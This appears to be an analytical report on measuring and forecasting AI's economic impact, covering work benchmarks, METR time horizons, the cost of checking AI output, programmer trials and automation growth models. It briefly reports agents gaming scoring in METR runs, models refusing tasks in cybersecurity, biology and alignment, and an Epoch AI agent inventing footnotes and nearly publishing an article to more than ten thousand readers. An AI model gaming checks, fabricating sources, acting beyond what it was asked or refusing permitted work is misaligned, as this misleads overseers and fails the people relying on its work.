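The function φ is largest when a question's difficulty equals a model's ability. A question that every model can answer, or that none can, does not help rank them. Exposure runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers or models can fully predict. As models improve, only the harder questions remain useful, and writing more of them requires scarce experts. This conclusion follows from the formal model's assumptions, and the paper's labour-market data come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts. Still, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks no longer separated the best models. Measuring a trend over several years therefore requires combining several benchmarks.

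### Benchmarks built from paid work

Some newer benchmarks start from work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from real work products, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a customer support conversation. There are 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. Wan and colleagues estimate that the set cost more than $500,000 to produce. Experts in the occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's and choose the better one or call a tie.

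*GDPval*, in its conference version, describes the best models as approaching experts in work quality. *The GDPval leaderboard*, published by Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data, lists a top score of 79.9% on the public tasks. If this is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, as in the original scoring, the best system now matches or beats the professional about four times out of five.

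The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That score predates every leading model of late 2026, so it is useful mainly for comparison with the first GDPval results, published a month earlier. In those results, the best models were close to matching professionals on about half the tasks.

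*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which presents a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the best model scores 12%. The benchmark's website lists 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law, chip design and biology, made with 14 partner companies. In one finance task, described by Under30CEO, the agent works on a fictional private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has up to eight hours and must find the relevant facts among some 2,000 files.

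| Benchmark | What a task contains | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A request for one piece of professional work, with the information needed to do it | Experts compare it with a professional's work | 79.9% on the public tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project with the client's brief and files | People judge whether a client would accept it | 2.5% at launch in October 2025 |
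| GDPx | A simulated workplace in which the agent must find what it needs, with an eight-hour limit | Pass or fail, averaged over three attempts | 12% in November 2026 |

Much of the difference between benchmarks and real work comes from who gathers the context. SemiAnalysis objects that GDPval puts every necessary detail in the prompt, whereas workers spend much of their time finding out what matters. The benchmarks that Wan and colleagues generated also include the necessary details, because their procedure discards any invented request that lacks the information needed to answer it. In an office, the AI may also be unable to access that information. When Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot, privacy rules and proprietary systems were the main obstacles to further time savings, apart from inherent limits such as the inability to do physical work.

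The two benchmarks are also scored differently. A GDPval answer can contain a mistake and still win if the professional's version is worse, whereas a GDPx task passes or fails as a whole. For illustration, if a task required twenty separate steps and an agent got each one right 90% of the time, it would complete the task in about 12% of attempts. The same agent could therefore do well on short tasks and badly on long ones.

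To measure the frontier, SemiAnalysis set out to build a test that the best models would mostly fail, since an easier one would have separated the models less well. The 14 partners also sell training data to AI companies, as Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* notes, so they stand to gain from showing where models fall short. Neither 12% nor 79.9% estimates the share of professional work that AI can do, because both scores depend on which tasks the test makers chose to include.

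Each figure also has measurement problems. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis complained that human experts agreed with each other on only 71% of a set of GDPval comparisons. If there are no ties and each expert independently picks the better piece of work with the same probability, 71% agreement implies that an expert is right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of comparisons, so a score near 80% would be close to the maximum, and further improvement in the models would barely raise it.

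Tamindir reports that on GDPx, every model scored zero in law and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Since each field has the same weight, the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, must have averaged nearly 15% in the other nine fields to score 12% overall. But GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field, so a model that could do 15% of legal tasks like these would still fail all 19 about one time in twenty.

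Safety filters also lowered some scores. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra moves from third to first when the ranking excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where filters hold back the Claude and GPT models. A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it, but only the model that refuses would improve if its developer changed a policy.

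SemiAnalysis also rejects the idea that a benchmark should represent the whole economy. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where advanced AI earns a high return. That choice is sensible for predicting AI companies' revenue but less suitable for predicting GDP, because a large gain in chip design may add little to GDP if the bigger sectors they omitted hardly change.

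### What a single index can predict

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. SWE-bench Verified falls short on this if people read its score as the share of software faults a model can fix, because METR found that a fix can pass the tests without being acceptable. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what matters* (2025) and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

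Forecasters often avoid relying on any one benchmark by combining many into a single index. Ho and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They could link old, easy benchmarks to new, hard ones because many models have scores on several benchmarks. Such an index outlasts its component benchmarks and averages out some of their faults, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's capabilities.

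*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested this assumption on a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, with one model at two effort settings counted as two configurations. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, are "economic", meaning they imitate paid or multi-step work. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results are based on those.

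Part of the study used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden abilities that would explain why some test results rise and fall together. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. Zhu then removed the part of every score that release date predicts and checked whether the four economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. Under a rule set before the analysis, a factor counted only if it was stronger than random data would produce. Only a single general factor passed, so by this test the economic benchmarks measured nothing distinct.

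Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, first with a simple average and then with three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the factors raised this to 80.8%. The gain is small, but its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. It also depends on the statistical method, because linear methods, which fitted best, predicted better with several factors, while methods based on decision trees predicted better with the single average. The factors improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks at least as much. So the single average misses something about the models, but Zhu has no evidence that what it misses is specifically economic.

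Wan and colleagues found that their benchmarks for individual occupations predicted GDPval scores better than general capability benchmarks did. But they compared only ten models, and GDPval is itself a benchmark.

The 77% is somewhat encouraging for forecasters, because someone who can predict the index can also predict roughly how a new model will rank on GDPval. But part of that success comes from comparing models released many months apart, since newer ones tend to be better at everything. Zhu estimated that accounting for release date lowers the general factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, but the interval runs from a rise of 5.3 to a drop of 32.7. The problem is worse for economic effects. AI revenue, the number of users and the index have all risen since 2023, so a line relating any two of them will fit well whether or not one causes the other.

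An index also ranks models but doesn't measure how much useful work a model with a given score can do. The best models of autumn 2026 score near 80% on one benchmark that simulates professional work and near 12% on another, and averaging the two doesn't give the share of a law firm's work that those models could take over. A forecaster needs data on output to convert index points into output, and Zhu's study has none. Zhu leaves open whether any of these scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

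Narrow scores may therefore be the most useful for predicting impact. Suppose the general index rises by the same amount in each of the next two years, but models start to pass GDPx's legal tasks only in the second. Someone forecasting AI's effect on law firms would have good reason to treat the second year as different, even though the index rose equally in both. They would next want to know how often a lawyer could use the work without redoing it.

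## Reliability and the cost of checking

If an AI system produces a usable contract review four times out of five, a law firm still has to find out which reviews are usable. The time saved depends on how often the system succeeds and how long a lawyer needs to check its work. The success rate depends on the length of the task.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps, one wrong step ruins the result, and a mistake in one step does not change the chance of a mistake in another. A system that gets each step right with probability *p* finishes the task with probability p^100. At 99% a step it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. The same improvement increases the length of task it can complete about half the time from 69 steps to 693, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

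Independence fails when a system notices and repairs its mistakes. If it catches nine out of ten before they do damage, a 1% error rate is effectively 0.1%. Programming agents do this when they run their own code, read the error message and try again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

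Failures also cluster in particular tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore complete some of the failed tasks but not others.

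### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
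2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring and correct those scores.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, which comes to

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%. For GPT-5 the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon only 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

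Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8. If the curve held at higher reliability, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth. Its success rate fell more gradually with task length than a constant error rate would imply, as one would expect if some long tasks are easy for it and some short ones are too hard.

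The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project well might need far less time.

### The latest figures and the ceiling

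OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test, which had few very long tasks, and the human times for those tasks were more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

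On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same account gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

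The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The rate depends partly on which tasks the test includes. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, included the uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of one 40-hour working week could become anything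 from 17 to 92 hours. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled professionals, which could also change the doubling time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. A tenfold gain from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in horizons may have needed less technical progress than it appears, so forecasters should give more weight to the trend above 30 minutes.

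### Horizons for other kinds of work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a METR finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which the AI operates software by looking at the screen and moving the cursor, than for programming. A five-hour horizon on programming would correspond to three to seven and a half minutes on computer use. Both horizons grew at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year, which would put computer use about three years behind programming.

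If the delay were a constant three years, forecasters could use progress in one field to date progress in another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in several fields, but cautions that the data for many of them are less robust than METR's own. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. At two doublings a year, each factor of ten adds about 20 months to the delay, so a forecaster would need to know how many factors of ten separate programming from, say, nursing administration.

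Some kinds of work may not yet have a trend to extend, because if models fail every attempt at a kind of task, there is no time horizon to measure and so no doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

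Horizons are also shorter on the daily work of AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By that measure, the 50% horizon inside OpenAI was a few hours, while the best models' horizon on METR's tests at the time was about a week. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

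In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Naam puts the horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Projections based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. These ratios are rough, since Naam derives the projections from a general capability index and adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the difference also comes from how task length is measured, because an expert who knows the codebase may finish a task up to ten times faster than the programmers METR timed.

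Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. That growth matters more to forecasters than the gap's size, because they can divide out a fixed ratio. But five months is a short period, and OpenAI's success rates on multi-hour tasks at least doubled between March and October. Progress could be fast at the 50% level and slow at 80%, in which case people who need dependable output would see less improvement than the headline trend implies.

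### When checking pays

A simple calculation shows why reliability matters so much to the user. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Instructing the AI takes 5 minutes and checking its output takes 20. A share *q* of outputs is usable, and the worker redoes the rest from scratch. The expected time is

**25 + (1 − q) × 60 minutes**

The AI saves time only if this is less than 60, so *q* must exceed 25/60, or about 42%. At *q* = 0.5 the AI cuts the worker's time by 8%, and at *q* = 0.9 by about 48%. Even perfect output cuts it by only 58% if somebody still checks it.

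Combining this with the 100-step task shows how sharply the benefit can change. The figures are an illustration.

| Success per step | Usable outputs | Expected time | Compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 77 minutes | 28% slower |
| 99% | 37% | 63 minutes | 5% slower |
| 99.5% | 61% | 49 minutes | 19% faster |
| 99.9% | 90% | 31 minutes | 49% faster |
| 99.99% | 99% | 26 minutes | 57% faster |

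Raising reliability from 98% to 99% per step makes no difference to a sensible worker, who would do the task by hand in either case. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% halves the time. Value can therefore jump while scores rise smoothly, and someone watching only the scores would not see the jump coming.

The break-even point depends on how long checking takes. If an automatic test cuts it to 2 minutes, the AI is worth using once 12% of its outputs are good. If a lawyer needs 50 minutes to check a one-hour piece of work, 92% must be good. This helps explain why AI became useful early in programming and mathematics, where computers do much of the checking. It also means a faster way to check can be as useful as a better model.

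The expected time also depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. At *q* = 0.5, a second attempt after each failure reduces it from 55 minutes to 52.5 if the attempts are independent. If the AI always fails on the same tasks, as GPT-5 did on a third of METR's tasks, the second attempt is wasted and the expected time rises to 67.5 minutes. But a worker who could recognise those tasks in advance would give the AI only the others and average 42.5 minutes. The same model can therefore save an experienced user a lot of time and slow a beginner down.

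People often repair a flawed output, which takes less effort than starting again, but repairs don't always work. In February 2026 a writer at Epoch AI asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article for its newsletter from supplied data, then gave it about forty comments over two rounds. So many small errors remained that the writer preferred to rewrite the piece from scratch.

People can save more time by not checking the work. In the example, this saves 20 minutes a task but lets the errors through. At 99% reliability, skipping the check saves time overall if an uncaught error causes less than about 34 hours of extra work. At 90%, the limit is a little over four hours. Few people would leave an agent unsupervised, however fast it was, if it behaved like the one Epoch AI's writer used to move an article into the newsletter's publishing software. The agent invented the footnotes, and at one point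 its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand readers.

The table shows a jump for a single kind of task. Across an economy, tasks differ in length and in how hard they are to check, so they break even at different times and the total rises more smoothly. The total would rise suddenly only if many tasks broke even together, which could happen if AI overcame a weakness that had held them all back, such as clumsy use of office software.

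### METR's trials with programmers

Randomised trials can measure AI's net effect on how long work takes, including the time spent instructing it, checking its output and redoing its work. In the first half of 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether AI was allowed for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

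The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Willison recounts the explanations METR considered likely, several of which concern reliability. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them.

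These figures fit the checking model only loosely. A suggestion may be one small part of a task, so the 44% is not the *q* of the formula. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's code took 9% of the time. On a task that AI lengthened from 100 minutes to 119, that is about 11 minutes, too little to explain the whole slowdown. Inexperience may have contributed, since 56% of the participants had never used Cursor, the main tool in the trial, and the one person with more than 50 hours' practice worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier studies found a speedup among people who had no more experience with their tools.

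METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect. METR called the data an unreliable signal, mainly because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were increasingly missing from the study.

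More programmers now refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

A made-up example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 60% of the time on three of them and nothing on the others. The true saving is 18%. If the programmer withholds two of those three from the trial, the measured saving is 7.5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. Agents also made time harder to measure, because some participants worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how long the first task had taken.

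The first trial is good evidence about early-2025 tools in large, familiar projects, and the second is weak evidence that late-2025 tools were better. Neither tested anything like the systems of late 2026. The error in the programmers' own estimates is likely to stay relevant for longer, because many current claims about AI's benefits rely on users' reports. METR has considered assigning each person to work either with or without AI throughout, which would prevent them from choosing tasks. But even more people might then refuse to join, because they become less willing to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

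### Better models and professional output

Measuring how much a better model would help requires a trial of more than one model. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. The participants wrote reports, analysed test results and prepared slides, taking about 26 minutes per task on average. Experienced professionals graded the work out of seven, and a grade of five or more doubled the participant's $15 fee.

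Each year of progress in the models was associated with an 8% reduction in the time a task took, or about two minutes off a 25-minute task. The improvement was steady, with no visible jump, as one would expect from an average over many people and tasks. It was also slow compared with the growth in the time horizon, which more than tripled each year on METR's long-run trend. The short tasks may explain much of the difference, because half-hour tasks reveal little of a model's ability to handle ten-hour projects.

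The 8% may overstate the benefit of newer models. Merali's analysis places the workers without AI at month zero, alongside a hypothetical model from November 2022, so part of the trend could come from having any AI at all. On "agentic" tasks, which required several steps with outside tools, the reduction was 4.8% a year and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so this result is weak evidence about current agents that can operate software.

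Merali projects that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), the productivity gain on those tasks (175%) and labour's share of their cost (57%). Merali gets the 175% by assuming that the annual 8% continues and taking the halfway point of the decade. But the underlying formula uses the share of cost saved, which can't exceed 100%. Work that is 175% more productive costs about 64% less, and replacing 175% with 64% lowers the projection to roughly 7%. The calculation also assumes that every exposed task is worth automating.

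The results on quality suggest that human checking does not always make AI output safer to use. On analytical tasks, people without AI averaged a grade of 3.52. Models working alone improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, and the best scored above 6. People assisted by AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, improving the drafts of weak models but making those of the strongest models worse.

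Merali suggests that people cannot improve work that is much better than their own. The participants, most of whom came from an online recruitment platform, may also have edited more than they would in a job where they knew the AI's record. If the finding holds in workplaces, firms could gain a good deal from models they already have by changing who edits the output, or whether anyone does. This would not require a new benchmark milestone, but firms could do it safely only if they knew which outputs to leave unedited.

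## How slow tasks limit the gain from fast ones

Even if an AI system does its part of a job so well that nobody has to correct it, the rise in total output depends on how large that part is and on what happens to the rest of the job.

### The speed-up limit

Take a product that needs one hour of work, and let AI do a share *s* of that work *k* times faster. The rest still takes 1 − *s* hours, and the faster part takes *s*/*k*. Output per hour therefore rises by a factor of

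**1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)**

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. If *s* is 0.3, even making the fast tasks infinitely fast multiplies output by only 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Output at twice the speed | Output at ten times the speed | Output at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
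| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

At a share of 30%, most of the gain arrives by the time AI is ten times faster, and infinite speed adds only another 4%. Further progress on tasks that AI already does well raises *k*, and learning to do new tasks raises *s*. Someone who forecasts a software company's output from coding scores will overestimate it if the programmers spend most of the day on other work.

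The formula assumes that every product needs the same mix of tasks, and that workers can spend the time they save on the remaining tasks. Firms have some choice about the mix. A software company, for example, can write more features and test each one less.

### Weak links

Economists allow for that choice with the constant-elasticity production function. For two tasks done in amounts *X* and *Z*, output is

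**Y = (a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

Here *a* is the weight of the first task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace the other. When σ is near 0, the tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is above 1, enough of one task can make up for having none of the other. When σ is below 1, both tasks are essential and the scarcer one limits output, so economists call such tasks weak links.

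With two equally weighted tasks and an elasticity of 1/2, the function simplifies to *Y* = 2/(1/*X* + 1/*Z*). If *X* and *Z* are both 1, output is 1. If AI then increases *X* without limit and *Z* stays at 1, 1/*X* approaches zero and output approaches 2. Speeding up half of the work therefore at most doubles output, as long as people do the same amount of the other half as before.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the general limit. If the automated tasks make up a share *s* of total cost and the amount of everything else stays the same, output rises by at most a factor of

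**(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))**

At an elasticity of 1/2, this formula equals the speed-up limit. It covers even infinite productivity gains, unlike Hulten's theorem, a standard shortcut that multiplies a task's cost share by its productivity gain and is reliable only for small gains. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to the tasks that software performs, about 2% of US GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP.

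| What AI does in unlimited amounts | GDP gain at elasticity 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that software now does | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 14% | 50% | 238% |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows precisely for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by just under 19% (they write 18%). They cite Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but that is for capital and labour as a whole, not for individual tasks.

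Jones uses the 50% figure in a separate paper, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 442*. Spread over a decade, a gain of that size would add 4 to 5 percentage points a year to growth. That might meet the lower thresholds for a transformative effect, but growth would fall back once the change was complete.

### Quality and the O-ring model

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer applied similar reasoning to quality. His O-ring model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of a product is the quality of every task multiplied together. Ten tasks at 95% quality give a product worth 60% of its full value. If a machine does one of them perfectly, the value rises to 63%, a gain of about 3 points. If machines already do nine perfectly, doing the tenth perfectly raises the value from 95% to 100%, a gain of 5 points. Better machines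 therefore make it more valuable to do the remaining human task well.

*The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, explains how he and Avi Goldfarb applied the model to automation. A worker has a fixed amount of time, and the quality of each task depends on how much time the worker spends on it. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can put more care into strategy, so automating one task also improves the others.

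The effect can be large even with a mediocre machine. Suppose a worker splits the day equally between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the fraction of the day spent on it. If the value of the finished good is the two qualities multiplied together, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A machine then takes over one task at quality 0.5, the same as the worker achieved. The worker now spends the whole day on the other task and does it at quality 1, so the good's value doubles to 0.5. A machine would then have to do that task perfectly to replace the worker there too.

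Gans also concludes that automating one task changes the return to automating another, so firms may wait a long time and then adopt several tools at once. Gans adds that two jobs with the same average exposure to AI may change very differently, depending on whether the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks or spread across the whole job.

### Why the last tasks may matter most

In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with an elasticity of 0.3, each halving of the share of work that still needs people multiplies output by about 1.35. Automating the first half of the economy's work therefore raises output by 35%, and so does going from 98% to 99%. With 95% of the work fully automated, output is only 3.6 times its original level, but it grows without limit as the remaining share approaches zero. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth speeds up only after AI has removed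 the vast majority of weak links.

The length of the delay depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, firms hand a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply than people. At that moment machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in American private business and 9.5 in the computer industry. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023.

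These estimates depend on a shaky measurement, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on machines' advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The simulations of the future also include research, which has its own weak links, as it does in AI laboratories. More automation produces more ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per head in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless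 some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so the model must stop being a useful guide some time before then.

In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth eventually explodes if machines can do every task, but falls to a low rate if 3% of tasks always need people. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If the model is right, forecasters could not tell from decades of growth figures whether an explosion was coming. Evidence about whether machines can do the hardest tasks, such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building, would be more informative.

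### Chains of steps

These models treat tasks as separate, but much work is a sequence in which each step uses the result of the last. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist can ask AI for the draft alone, or for the data, the analysis and the draft in a single request. Either way, a person checks only the draft. Adding a neighbouring step to the AI's chain of tasks requires no extra check, but it gives the AI one more chance to fail.

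Firms may automate neighbouring steps together because one check can cover both. Suppose an analysis takes 10 minutes by hand, and checking a draft based on it takes 20 minutes. AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and after a failure the worker runs the AI again and checks again. If the worker does the analysis and AI writes the draft, the expected time is 10 + 20/0.9, or about 32 minutes. If AI does both steps and the worker checks only the draft, the expected time is 20/0.81, or about 25 minutes. Automating both steps saves time even if a separate check of the analysis would take 12 minutes, longer than doing the analysis by hand.

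In this example, the worker should hand the analysis to AI only if the AI gets it right at least 69% of the time. Improving its accuracy from 40% to 65% saves no time, while improving it from 70% to 95% saves about 8 minutes. As with the time spent checking, the benefit can jump while the model's scores rise smoothly.

The gain also depends on where the tasks AI does well fall in the sequence. An earlier version of the paper by Demirer, Horton and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can delegate the background research, slides and examples to AI as one block. A tutor does similar work in short bursts between a student's questions, so can't delegate it all at once.

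Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested these ideas on records of which work tasks people give to Anthropic's Claude. Steps done by AI are next to each other more often than they would be by chance. AI is also more likely to do a given step in workflows where it does the neighbouring ones, and it does a smaller share of the steps in workflows where the steps suited to it are scattered. Practitioners had recorded the order of the steps for one dataset, and a language model supplied it for the other. The results fit the theory, but some workflows may be more digital than others, which would make all their steps easier to automate.

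Chains save less time than they appear to if people are slower to check work they did not do themselves. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* reproduces an argument by the economist Philip Trammell about a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI does all the writing, the programmer saves half the day only if debugging takes no longer than before. If debugging the unfamiliar code takes twice as long, the programmer saves nothing. In the data scientist's case, the longer chain loses its advantage if not having done the analysis raises the time needed to check the draft from 20 minutes to more than 26.

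Trammell's argument also suggests that automating the second half of a job has a much larger effect than automating the first, because then nobody has to work with unfamiliar material. He reports that an experiment by Shen and Tamkin found roughly the effect he had predicted.

### What happened to software output

Software is the best place to test these theories because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table gives developers' output after they adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

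| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

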